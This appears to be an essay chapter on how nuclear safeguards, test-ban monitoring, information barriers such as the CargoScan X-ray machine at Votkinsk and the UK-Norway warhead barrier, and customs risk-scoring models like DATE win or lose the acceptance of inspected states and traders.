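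By 2012 the agency meant to extend the approach to every state with a safeguards agreement. Its annual report that year described its internal procedures in more detail than before, including "state-specific factors" that many diplomats did not recognise. At the Board meeting in June, several states asked what the concept was and which countries it already covered. Russia soon became the leading critic. Its delegation accused the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors".

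Some of the objections were about equal treatment. The agency wanted to consider the quality of a state's own accounting system, how well the state cooperated, and inspectors' past experience there. Some governments thought the first factor would count against developing countries, which are less likely to have an advanced system. Others doubted that anyone could measure cooperation without guessing at a state's intentions. Some also suspected that the agency would use the concept to claim powers that only the additional protocol gives it.

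Information from third parties was more sensitive because the agency had recently relied on it. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations, in a case that Mayhew says relied largely on American intelligence. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, complained at a 2014 symposium that the agency seemed to expect members to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He feared that the agency might become a supranational body for analysing intelligence.

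Both complaints stemmed from the loss of a fixed rule. A state can calculate its own material unaccounted for and see whether the figure exceeds the threshold. It cannot check its state-level approach in the same way, because the agency does not share that document and consults the state mainly about inspections on its territory. Mechanical rules like the old criteria make it easier to notice when an inspector treats one country more harshly than another.

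Russia had little reason to fear a false alarm about itself, because it is a nuclear-weapon state and inspectors check only facilities selected under an agreement that it offered voluntarily. Hibbs looks for a political motive. President Putin told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend Russian interests more vigorously, and Russian diplomats in Vienna knew that former staff of American laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the new safeguards. The speech cannot explain the whole dispute, since the first objections came a month earlier. Russia had also not always disapproved of third-party information. It gave the agency information about South Africa's weapons programme in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it supplied material that cast doubt on American claims about Iraq. Hibbs nevertheless thinks Russia asked good questions that the agency had to answer.

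### The Secretariat's replies

The first attempt at an answer, a report to the Board in August 2013, made things worse. Diplomats who attended the meeting recall one senior official saying that the state-level concept differed from the earlier scheme and another saying that the two were the same. The agency then appointed a new head of safeguards, collected written questions from its members and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. This work led to the supplementary document of August 2014.

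The IAEA responded to concerns about equal treatment by promising to apply the same process to all states with the same type of agreement, and said the concept gave nobody new rights or obligations. It also said its list of six state-specific factors was complete. Besides the three that had caused trouble, the factors are the type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn, the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities, and whether particular measures, such as remote cameras, are possible there. The agency broke "cooperation" down into things someone can look up, such as whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how the state responds to questions.

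Mayhew finds this convincing because dates and visas can be counted, but counting late reports does not settle how many extra inspections a late report should bring. Jill Cooley, a safeguards specialist he quotes, offers a stronger reassurance. She points out that poor cooperation does not change the routes open to a state, so the agency's objectives and their order of priority stay the same.

The agency answered objections to third-party information partly by comparing quantities. It receives around 700,000 entries in accounting reports every year, compared with about 150 reports of nuclear purchases that a supplier refused. It also said that it had found some third-party information not credible, and that it always began by approaching the state concerned. Mayhew adds that before the invasion of Iraq the agency quickly recognised that documents used to justify the war were "not authentic".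 This is good evidence that it can resist a powerful member. The figures are less persuasive, because one tip about a hidden site may matter more than a year of routine entries, and the agency itself calls third-party information potentially important.

The agency answered the charge of subjective judgement by saying that path analysis considers only what a state could do, not what it intends. That claim is harder to defend once the paths have to be ranked. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), a conference paper on one proposed method, describes the output as a list of paths "ranked by their attractiveness for the State". Attractiveness depends on whether a government cares most about speed, cost or secrecy, so the ranking requires an assumption about its priorities. Estimates of how long a path would take are also uncertain, because few states have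 ever tried one.

The 2014 document was much better received than its predecessor, even by some of the vocal critics. The agency had changed little of the substance, which suggests that much of the anger came from learning about the method late and in fragments. By the end of 2019, the agency had state-level approaches for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

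### Putting the judgement into software

Since then the agency has tried to leave its analysts less room to differ. Between 2019 and 2023 it reworked the method for states with the broader conclusion. Experts from 13 countries, Russia and the United States among them, and from the European Commission helped to define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that every evaluation group starts from the same figures. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, describe the software that now supports the work. An evaluation group uses it to analyse the routes and apply the agency's goals, and it then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections. The fixed rules that critics missed have thus partly returned, though they now govern how the agency plans its visits and no longer prescribe the same visits for everyone. (One of the paper's four authors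 works at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which will not reassure anyone who thinks Americans have too much influence over safeguards.)

The IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states by the middle of 2025. The expected number of inspections and similar visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few, but these were the states the agency had the fewest doubts about. The agency is now adapting the method for states that lack the broader conclusion or have no additional protocol. If the method leads to more inspections, it will probably do so in those states, whose governments have more reason to complain.

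Most of the open opposition has faded. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, supported the concept but asked for more information as the agency develops it. Russia still objects. Its *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states. In Russia's view, they will remain one until the Board has received a comprehensive report and taken a decision. Mayhew holds that such a technical change never needed the Board's approval, so the two sides disagree about both the inspector's method and who may change it.

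Kondratenkov also demanded that the agency rely only on information whose credibility the Secretariat is prepared to defend in open debate. That would let an accused state answer the evidence against it. But governments that obtain information secretly might stop sharing it, which would make the agency less likely to find the next hidden programme.

### MOSAIC, Palantir and Iran

In 2025 suspicion of outside influence extended to the IAEA's software. Between 2015 and 2018 the agency had modernised its safeguards department's information systems in a project called MOSAIC. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that these systems included software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that sells to armed forces and intelligence services. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Commentators then began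 to claim that a Palantir algorithm had produced the agency's findings. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has denied this.

The modernisation project is documented, but the claim about the algorithm remains an allegation, and the findings can be explained without it. Inspectors took samples at places Iran had never declared, laboratories found uranium particles in them, and the agency did not consider Iran's explanations credible. A program that links names, places and documents could not have produced those particles. It could have influenced which places inspectors asked to visit, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. The older Russian objection applies better to this case than the newer one about algorithms, because some of the leads came from Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018.

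The IAEA reported more modest uses of artificial intelligence in 2025. Image-recognition software helps inspectors review footage from surveillance cameras. The agency has authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Machine learning helps to collect published material, which an analyst then validates. The department also has a chatbot, mainly for administrative work, built on a language model that runs offline on the agency's premises. The first two uses reduce the amount of material a person has to review. An error can still matter, because an inspector may never see an image that the software passed over.

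### A data centre that leaves the verdict to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates automated analysis from the final judgment more strictly. The treaty has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect signs of explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna which, under the treaty's protocol, processes the signals automatically, has human analysts review the results, and issues bulletins of the events detected.

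The centre then screens the events by standard criteria to set aside those consistent with earthquakes or with human activity other than a nuclear explosion, such as mine blasting. An annex to the protocol lists the features it may use. One is depth, because nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down. Another is the ratio of the strength of waves along the Earth's surface to that of waves through its interior, which is usually higher for an earthquake than for an explosion.

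If the centre cannot use the screening criteria to attribute an event to another cause, it still does not call the event a nuclear test. The protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states, which can obtain the underlying data and repeat the analysis themselves. A state that distrusts the standard criteria can also ask the centre to apply the state's own criteria to the bulletins, free of charge.

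This arrangement made it fairly easy to bring in a learned model. Before anyone can screen an event, a program has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same source. The existing software often missed small events or assembled false ones from unrelated signals. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed an alternative called NET-VISA, which looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals together. It treats an event as less probable if a sensitive station near the supposed source recorded nothing. It learns how reliable each station is from past bulletins that analysts have corrected. The data centre first used NET-VISA alongside the old software to suggest extra events, which its analysts could accept or reject. A false candidate at this stage wastes some of an analyst's time but does not lead to an accusation.

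Russia treats the two regimes differently. In the same speech in which he called the state-level approaches an experiment, Kondratenkov promised full support for the organisation preparing the test-ban treaty. He also said that in 2023 Russia had completed its part of the monitoring network, the second largest of any country's. Russia therefore accepts large-scale automatic processing where the criteria are in a treaty text, it has access to the data and it draws its own conclusions. This is a smaller concession than it might seem, because a suspicious event cannot lead to an on-site inspection under the treaty until the treaty takes effect. Kondratenkov described the network as operating in test mode until then.

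## How have states let an instrument judge their secrets without revealing them?

The test-ban data centre can give every member state its raw data because few governments mind sharing records of tremors. In some other inspections, the raw data would reveal secrets. A detailed measurement of the radiation from a nuclear warhead would help someone work out its design, and a full chemical analysis at a drug factory could expose an unpatented process. The inspected state may still allow the measurement if the instrument compares the result with an agreed criterion and shows the inspector only the answer, such as a green or red light. Engineers call this an information barrier.

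Both sides have to trust the instrument. The inspected state, or host, must be sure that it leaks no secrets, for example through a radio or a hidden memory chip. Establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the instrument measures the object and that nobody has rigged it to pass everything. Establishing this is called authentication.

It is hard to do both for one device. If the inspectors build it, the host may suspect a hidden memory, and if the host builds it, the inspectors may suspect a hidden switch. Examining the device beforehand helps only until one side is alone with it again. Once it has measured a warhead, the host won't want it to leave the building, so the inspectors can't take it home and check it either. (Secure enclaves and double-blind evaluation are attempts to solve the same problem for AI models.)

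### A chemical analysis that reports only matches

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors can analyse samples on site with portable equipment. According to the OPCW, they extract the sample with a solvent and inject it into an instrument that combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the compounds through a long, thin tube, from which they emerge at different times. The spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments, and the pattern of their masses is used to identify the compound. If two compounds emerge together, a program called AMDIS separates their patterns.

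The inspectors could identify much of what the plant handles by comparing these fingerprints with large general libraries. In the restricted or "blinded" mode, the software blocks those libraries and reports only matches with the OPCW's own database. The inspectors learn whether the sample contains a listed chemical without learning about the plant's other products.

The database held validated data on more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals, according to an older OPCW count. A panel of specialists, the Validation Group, evaluates proposed entries under the rules in the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024). The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, then approves the additions. All member states can obtain the database, so a government can look up beforehand what the software can report about its plants.

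If a sample contains an unlisted chemical, the software shows no match. This protects an honest company's secrets, but it can also hide a new weapon. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to a family that the schedules did not cover until 2020. The OPCW's scientific advisers had already called for data on relevant unscheduled chemicals. Each addition of such data makes the test harder to evade but slightly reduces what a plant can keep secret.

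The blinded mode can also work against an innocent plant. If a harmless compound resembles a listed one, the inspector sees only the suspicious match, when a general library could have shown that the harmless compound fits better. The convention gives the host some protection by letting it watch the analysis and keep part of every sample. The inspectors can also send samples to at least two outside laboratories, but those laboratories can work out the structure of a compound that no database contains, so the host must then rely on confidentiality rules instead of the instrument to protect its secrets. A company with valuable secrets may therefore prefer the blinded test even at some risk of a false alarm.

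### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20 but allowed a larger one, the SS-25. A factory at Votkinsk in the Urals had assembled both, and its missiles left by rail in closed canisters. The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate and X-ray the canisters. The American machine for this was called CargoScan.

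The inspectors needed to see only the size of the missile's second stage, which differs between the two types. The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, therefore restricted the image to the top and bottom edges of that stage, leaving out a band 139 cm wide along the middle. The edges were enough to show the stage's length because they show where the straight part of the casing ends.

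The agreement also let the Soviet side check that the machine stayed within these limits. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile and measure the beam with their own equipment. Their staff attached radiation detectors to the exterior of the railcar, both within and beyond the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan. If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it in front of the Soviet escorts and start again. Images within the limits stayed in storage at the gate, with paper copies signed by both sides.

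In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets worried about what powerful X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details the machine might reveal.

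On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate, and the Soviet side refused to let it through the scanner. Both sides watched over it in a nearby building for eight days. Meanwhile, the factory's fines from the Soviet Defence Ministry for late delivery reached $27,000. On 9 March the Americans asked the Soviet side to open the canister, as the treaty allowed. They shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which pointed to an SS-25, because the SS-20 had two. The railcar then left unscanned over American objections. Two more missiles left the same day after inspections by hand.

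The American Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing the machine's capabilities under the December agreement. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles. The United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity", a milder category than a violation.

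The Soviet side let foreigners look directly at a missile while refusing to let them X-ray one, so it can't have been trying to hide the missile's outward shape. An inspector with a torch sees only the surface and takes no recording home. The host could not judge as easily what an X-ray machine could see and keep, and a written limit on the image did not remove that doubt until the two sides had also agreed how to run the machine. This fits the idea that objections fade when the same test shows the inspector less, or at least when the host can verify how much it shows. But the Soviet government also had reasons to settle that had nothing to do with the machine. The settlement came after a protest at the highest diplomatic level, and opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, were using the delay as proof that the treaty could not be verified.

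### Three detectors and two keys

The same treaty also allowed American inspectors at missile bases to measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that an SS-25, which has one warhead, gives off a different pattern of neutrons from an SS-20, which has three. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base with each type of missile, and later inspectors compared their own readings with those benchmarks.

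The United States and Soviet Union agreed on a way for each side to check the detectors:

1. The inspecting side brings three detectors into the country.
2. The host picks one to buy. It has 30 days to study it and decide whether to permit the type.
3. The other two go into a store that opens only with both sides' keys, inside containers that would show tampering.
4. The host may partly dismantle these two while the inspectors watch, as long as it does no damage.
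5. Before each inspection, the inspectors examine the containers and test that the detectors still work.

The first two steps are useful because the host freely chooses which detector to take home. If the inspectors had hidden a recorder in one of the three detectors, the host would have had a one-in-three chance of taking that one home. If they had hidden recorders in all three, the host would have been certain to take one. The host could study its own detector far more thoroughly than the pair in the store. The inspectors could rely on the stored pair because the host never had sole access to them. If someone had tampered with every container, the host could examine a fresh detector, and the inspectors could then use it.

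The agreement also gave the host the final decision on certification. If the host's escorts remained convinced that a piece of equipment could do more than the treaty required, the inspectors had to leave it behind, and both team leaders recorded their views for their governments.

### A warhead barrier designed by both sides

The INF instruments only had to tell one missile from another. A future disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead and then follow it through dismantlement. Using inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would also raise a legal problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make such weapons and forbids those countries to seek that help, so an inspector who learned a warhead's design could put both countries in breach.

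Britain and Norway began to study this problem together in the 2000s, with help from VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) presents effective verification as an important precondition for nuclear disarmament. Hoibraten (2011) calls the project the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The partners started with what they considered the easiest task, verifying the dismantlement of a single warhead. They concluded that they needed both managed access, in which the host controls where inspectors go and what they see, and an information barrier.

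British and Norwegian engineers jointly designed the hardware and software for an information barrier, and planned from the start for inspectors to authenticate the result. A detector next to a closed container picks up a mixture of classified and unclassified signals. The barrier separates and processes these, and passes only unclassified data to the display. Joint design means that neither side has to accept a sealed device from the other, but it does not settle who keeps the finished device before an inspection.

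For the exercises, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. Luvania's inspectors first visited in 2008 to get to know the site, and returned in June 2009 to monitor a dismantlement in a mock-up facility in Norway. According to the UK government (2010), the second visit was the first field test of the barrier, with two prototypes. In 2010 the British played Torland and hosted a first visit to study how safety and security rules affect verification.

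The role swap let British weapons experts experience the limits an inspector works under, and it kept real secrets out of the exercises. The UK government (2012) explains that the "Odin class" weapon in the first two exercises was a source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that no warhead uses as its explosive. The tests could therefore show that a jointly built device works in the field and that inspectors and hosts can agree on how to use it, but not whether a weapons laboratory would certify it for use beside a real warhead, where a leak could reveal real secrets.

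A working barrier can confirm that an object has a property, such as containing a certain material, but not that it is a warhead, because a host could put that material in an empty casing. Inspectors would also need seals, cameras and an unbroken record of the object's movements from the missile to the workshop, all of which raise further access problems. Work on the barrier was still going on in 2015, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). By then the partners had also run six exercises with students from countries including Egypt, Russia and the United States, to study what gives people confidence in an inspection. No treaty yet requires a state to submit a warhead to such a device.

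### Template or threshold

A barrier can check either whether a warhead passes a threshold, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium, or whether it matches a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

If the inspector sees only the result, a template comparison reveals less than a threshold test. A match shows that two objects are alike, but not how much plutonium either contains. A threshold test reveals whether the amount is above or below a set value, and repeating it with different thresholds would reveal more. If an inspector knew only that a warhead contained up to 8 kg, three tests that each halved the range would narrow the amount to within 1 kg, and ten would narrow it to within 8 grams. The host can prevent this by agreeing to a single threshold well below the true amount, but if that threshold were 2 kg, any container holding 2 kg of plutonium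 would pass as a warhead.

The ranking changes if the device fails or the inspector cheats. A threshold device holds only a published number before it measures anything, and the host can insist that it erase each measurement afterwards. A template device has to keep a detailed measurement of a real warhead for as long as inspections continue, and anyone who extracted that measurement would have the secret. The two sides also have to prevent anyone from replacing the template and make sure that the warhead they measured to make it was real, since a template made from a fake would match later fakes.

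A threshold is therefore safer for a state that mainly fears a leak, but a template is harder to fool. The American neutron benchmarks were a template without a barrier, because the inspectors saw the actual readings. The Soviet Union could accept that, presumably because a neutron reading taken outside a canister reveals far less about a warhead's design than a full radiation measurement.

### Sharing the operator's own instruments

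In civil nuclear plants the secrets are usually less dangerous, and the host often wants the inspector to use an instrument that is already there. The IAEA calls such instruments joint-use equipment. It says in a presentation that the agency can share the costs and may get data that its own instruments could not provide, and that inspections may burden operators less and staff may receive less radiation. It also warns that outsiders may come to doubt the independence of its conclusions.

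The doubt is serious for the D statistic. If the operator's value and the inspector's come from the same scale, they will agree even if the scale is wrong, and the test can no longer detect a falsified instrument. An operator also knows the shared equipment's weaknesses and has direct access to its data.

Before the agency authorises an instrument for safeguards, its own experts or an outside body must therefore look for ways to defeat it, on the assumption that the operator is trying to cheat with the state's support. Inspectors also need data authentication. In a typical scheme, electronics close to the sensor use a secret key to attach a code to each reading. If someone later alters the reading, it no longer matches its code. The operator can receive a copy of the data without being able to change the inspector's copy.

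The code protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. An operator could still place the wrong object in front of the detector, so inspectors also need seals, cameras or calibration checks with their own sources. These measures complicate the design and raise its cost, which reduces the savings that made sharing attractive. The operator may also have reservations, because the shared data can include commercially sensitive details of how it runs the plant.

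## Why do traders tolerate customs risk scoring, and where have they fought it?

Traders have to tell customs what a container holds, who sold it, where it came from and what it cost, so an information barrier would protect little. The inspector keeps most of the secrets, and importers usually don't learn which score or rule held up their goods. Many tolerate this because the same system lets most goods through quickly. European importers have gone to court over a different calculation, which determines how much they owe.

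### Green, yellow or red

A risk engine is software that sorts import declarations as they arrive. *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes one that gives each declaration a risk score and one of three colours. Customs typically releases green goods at once, checks the documents for yellow goods, and both checks the documents and opens the container for red goods.

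Officers can write the rules themselves, for example by sending all footwear declared at under two dollars a pair to the red channel. Such rules are easy to understand, but they go out of date and smugglers learn to avoid them. Most countries without their own fraud-detection system use ASYCUDA, United Nations software that runs in more than 90 countries and handles simple rules. The engine can also pick consignments at random, or use a model trained on past inspections. Many systems mix these methods. In Brazil, according to WCO News, a trained model called SISAM estimated the probability of about 30 types of error in a declaration, while a separate program raised alerts under rules that people had written.

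### A model trained on Nigerian imports

Customs authorities rarely publish their models. An exception is DATE, which the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, developed with researchers in South Korea and Taiwan. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) describe it in full in *DATE*.

The model starts with the importer, broker, country, customs office, tariff code, quantity, weight, value and tax on the declaration. From these it calculates further figures, such as the value per kilogram and the tax as a share of the value. It also marks importers, brokers, goods and countries with a bad record. It marks an importer if its past fraud rate puts it in the worst tenth.

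The software then builds 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and whether there are more than five items. A declaration follows one path through each tree, and each path is a rule, so 100 rules fit every declaration. The next stage is trained to weight these rules by importer and type of goods, since a low value per kilogram may be a bad sign for used cars but normal for gravel. Finally, the model estimates the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in.

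Kim and colleagues used 1.9 million Nigerian customs declarations from 2013 to 2017. These were unusually useful because officers inspected nearly everything, so the data include the contents of consignments that a risk engine would have let through. The researchers trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on 2017, when 2.24 per cent of declarations were fraudulent. The table compares DATE with simpler ways of choosing what to inspect.

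| How customs chooses | Fraudulent share of goods checked, checking 1% | Fraudulent share, checking 10% | Share of all fraud found, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Highest declared value | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| Standard decision-tree model | 90% | 18% | 78% |
| DATE | 93% | 20% | 90% |

Most of the gain comes from using any learned model at all. DATE's main advantage over the standard model is that it recovers more of the missing revenue, 45 per cent against 25 per cent when customs checks 1 per cent of goods.

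The consequences for honest importers depend mostly on how many consignments customs decides to open. The test year had about 276,000 declarations. If officers check the 1 per cent with the highest risk scores, they open roughly 200 honest consignments. If they check the top 10 per cent, they find about 3,000 more frauds but also open about 22,000 more honest consignments.

These hit rates may overstate how well the model detects fraud. For each fraudulent declaration, the Nigerian system held both the importer's false figures and customs' corrections. Because of a technical fault, the researchers could get only the corrected figures, so the model may have learned to recognise corrections instead of false declarations. To test for this, they cut the values and taxes of the fraudulent declarations by about 40 per cent, and the hit rate at 1 per cent stayed above 92 per cent. This is only partly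 reassuring, because one of the model's inputs is the ratio between value and tax, which doesn't change if both shrink by the same factor.

DATE can also show which rules counted most in a given case. Kim and colleagues wanted this feature for the officers, who may resist a model whose results come without reasons and who have to calm angry traders. The trader does not necessarily see the explanation. Anyone can download the code, but each country trains the model on its own confidential declarations, so an importer can't use the code to find out its score.

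### From test data to the port

In March 2020 Nigeria began a pilot to compare results from the algorithm at the port of Tin Can with results from traditional methods at the port of Onne (WCO, 2020). Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) report in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* that changes in trade patterns could ruin the model's performance, a weakness that the live environment exposed and that a test on old data can't show.

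A model in use learns only from the consignments that officers open. If fraud moves to goods that the model rates as safe, officers don't open them, so no new data corrects the error. Kim and colleagues simulated this with several years of data from three African countries. They reduced inspections in steps from 100 to 10 per cent of consignments and retrained the model, DATE, each week on what those inspections would have found. In one country, DATE eventually secured only 16 per cent of the revenue that a perfect selection would have found, compared with 57 per cent when one check in ten was random. In the other two countries, the random checks made little difference and did no harm.

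Customs opens some honest traders' goods at random, partly to keep the model up to date. A trader may find this easier to accept than a high score, because a random check implies no suspicion and competitors are equally likely to face one.

Field evidence on risk scoring is mixed. In Madagascar, according to *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, giving inspectors outside advice on the value of high-risk imports raised fraud findings by 21.7 percentage points. In Senegal, however, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, let tax inspectors choose half of a year's audits and used a transparent risk score to select the rest. The audits selected by the score found 89 per cent less evasion. The researchers point to the inspectors' expertise and the limits of the data, and they estimate that even a machine-learning model would have done only moderately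 better. A business audited because of a score that predicts evasion poorly has a fair complaint, since the audit takes up its time and hardly helps the treasury.

Better tests are under way. In the Pakistani trial, planned for January to March 2026, customs was to inspect about 8,400 declarations fully, whatever colour the old engine had given them and without officers knowing that colour. Best and colleagues could then compare the old and new engines on the same goods, and the government would use the result to decide whether to buy the new one. A randomised trial in Paraguay, where corruption is part of the problem, was due to run until September 2026, according to IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*. It tests whether a machine-learning model can predict evasion more accurately and shorten inspection delays.

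### What traders get in return

Traders' attitudes to risk scoring depend partly on what it replaces. In Nigeria it would replace the inspection of almost everything, so importers there have good reason to welcome it. Even a model that stopped 22,000 honest consignments a year would let around 250,000 others through without inspection. In richer countries, customs offices already open no more than about 5 per cent of goods, so a better model mainly helps the treasury and the traders' honest competitors.

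The WTO agreement adds to the benefit by requiring customs to release goods before it has settled the duty, provided the trader has met the other requirements. Customs may ask for a guarantee no larger than needed to cover what the trader may owe, and it can audit the trader's books later. A dispute over 230 kilograms does the garlic importer much less damage once the garlic is on sale.

Authorised operators get more of this benefit. In exchange, they open their records and finances to customs and may have to show that their supply chain is secure. UNCTAD explains that customs then classifies them as low risk because of their track record. This protection is useful to large importers because the model's most confident flags are more often wrong for regular traders. Kim and colleagues looked at the most suspicious 1 per cent of declarations from new and regular importers. All of those from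 first-time importers were fraudulent, but 27 per cent of those from importers with more than 250 earlier declarations were honest.

Small firms may find it harder to qualify for lighter treatment. The WTO agreement requires governments to avoid restricting their participation, but only "to the extent possible". The companies that could best afford to challenge a risk-scoring system probably also get the lightest treatment from it, which may be one reason few of them seem eager to do so. The agreement also requires customs to use audit results in its risk management where practicable, so a clean audit can mean fewer stops.

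A trader who objects has some rights under the agreement. Article 4 gives anyone who receives an administrative decision from customs a right of appeal to a higher or independent authority, to a court, or to both. The decision must have a legal effect on that person's rights and obligations, so a demand for more duty clearly qualifies. An order to open a container may not, because it doesn't determine what the trader owes. Under Article 5, if a laboratory test of a sample taken on arrival gives an adverse result, customs may choose to allow a second test on request. It must then consider the new result but does not have to accept it. Duty bills are therefore easier to challenge than test results, and risk scores are the hardest to challenge.

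### Agreeing on the sum in advance

US customs audits work differently from secret selection. An importer may have made tens of thousands of entries, so auditors check a sample and project the errors onto the rest. Suppose a company made 10,000 entries and the auditors examine 200. They find $3,000 of unpaid duty, an average of $15 per entry, and bill the company for $150,000. Each sampled entry represents 50 entries, so if the company shows that a supposed $1,000 error was correct, its bill falls by $50,000.

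Under section 163.11 of the federal customs regulations (eCFR, the government's online edition), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may use sampling if checking every transaction is impossible or impractical, the plan follows generally recognised procedures, and the auditors carry it out as written. Before they start, the auditors must explain the plan and how they will project the results, and discuss the details with the company.

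The company can then accept the plan in writing, signed by a manager with authority to bind it. By accepting, it gives up the right to contest the plan or its methodology, and can challenge the sampling only for computational and clerical errors. It can still dispute how the auditors classified or valued the goods in the sample, including in court. If CBP changes the plan, acceptance of the change also needs a signature.

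Once the company in our example signs, it can still dispute the 1,000-dollar error but can no longer argue that 200 entries were too few. If most of its errors came from one supplier, it would want the auditors to sample that supplier's goods separately, and would have to ask for this before signing.

CBP can go ahead without the signature, because the regulation leaves the scope of the audit and the use of sampling to the agency's "sole discretion". A company that refuses to sign has at least not waived its objections to the method. The bargain is weaker than the one states made over nuclear accounts, where a state could stay out of the agreement altogether. Sampling does give the company some benefit, because the projection can also count overpayments in its favour where the rules allow offsetting.

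The best evidence that traders accept sampling is that they use it themselves. A company that finds its own mistakes can report them to CBP in a prior disclosure. CBP proposed formal rules on sampling in 2009 and adopted them in a final rule that also covers these disclosures (CBP 2011). Mondaq's *CBP amends audit procedures to allow use of sampling methods and offsets* notes that the change legalised what many traders had been doing for years. Sampling spared them from going through every entry, but they presumably would not have chosen it if they had expected it to overstate their debts.

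### When customs calculates the bill

European importers have challenged both extrapolation and the use of price statistics. In the Greencarrier case, Latvian customs found that a company had put goods under the wrong tariff code, applied the finding to identical goods it had imported earlier, and demanded more duty and a fine. The company objected that customs could no longer examine the earlier goods. *Retroactive collection of customs duties for inspection of the same goods* reports that the company lost in 2014. TaxLive's *Greencarrier Freight Services Latvia* explains the reasoning of the EU Court of Justice. One article of the customs code lets officers extend the findings of a partial examination only to goods in the same declaration, before release, but a separate article on checks after release lets them extend the findings to earlier declarations.

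This method extrapolates more crudely than an American audit does, because it relies on the goods being the same and needs no random sample. It works well for a wrong tariff code, which applies to every identical item, but would work badly for a wrong price, since the price can change with each order.

Checks on declared prices have caused more trouble. EU customs authorities compare declared values with a "lowest acceptable price", which is half the average import price across the EU for goods with the same tariff code. If the average for a type of shirt is 10 euros a kilogram, the threshold is 5. Halving the average is meant to leave room for honest bargains, but an average is a poor guide to the value of a particular bale of shirts. Ploum's *Conditions for applying the lowest acceptable price in customs valuation* (2026) points out that importers often deal in unbranded, unpackaged bulk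 goods that may be worth very little. An importer who really paid 2 euros a kilogram would owe duty on the 5-euro threshold instead.

The court ruled on this in January 2026 in the two Keladis cases, in which Greek customs suspected smugglers of undervaluing Turkish textiles. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the judgment allows customs to use the threshold to set a value only as a last resort, when the description of the goods is incomplete and officers can no longer examine them. Customs must first give the importer a chance to justify the declared price. It must also explain why it rejected the normal methods and disclose the data behind its own figure, so that the importer can decide whether to sue.

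Customs won some points too. The judges accepted that a government cannot simply give up on valuing goods because the importer's paperwork is poor. They allowed price data from a period of 48 months, although the normal starting point is 90 days. And customs may keep confidential information from its fraud-detection database out of its reasons, since disclosure could reveal how it detects fraud. An importer can thus demand the numbers used to calculate its bill without learning what made customs suspicious. (The general question of how much a party needs to see in order to contest a result comes up again with banks and AI developers.)

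Importers cannot insist on the best possible statistics either. In FAWKES, a Hungarian case, the court held in 2022 that customs has to ask other countries' authorities for data only if it is essential for finding the right value, according to Mondaq's *Determination of custom value*.

In these disputes, the importers contested what they owed, and the judges dealt with how customs had calculated it. This fits the idea that parties object most when a result costs them a lot. But a bill is easier to challenge in court than a risk score that nobody discloses, so the absence of challenges to how customs selects shipments for inspection is only weak evidence that traders approve of it.

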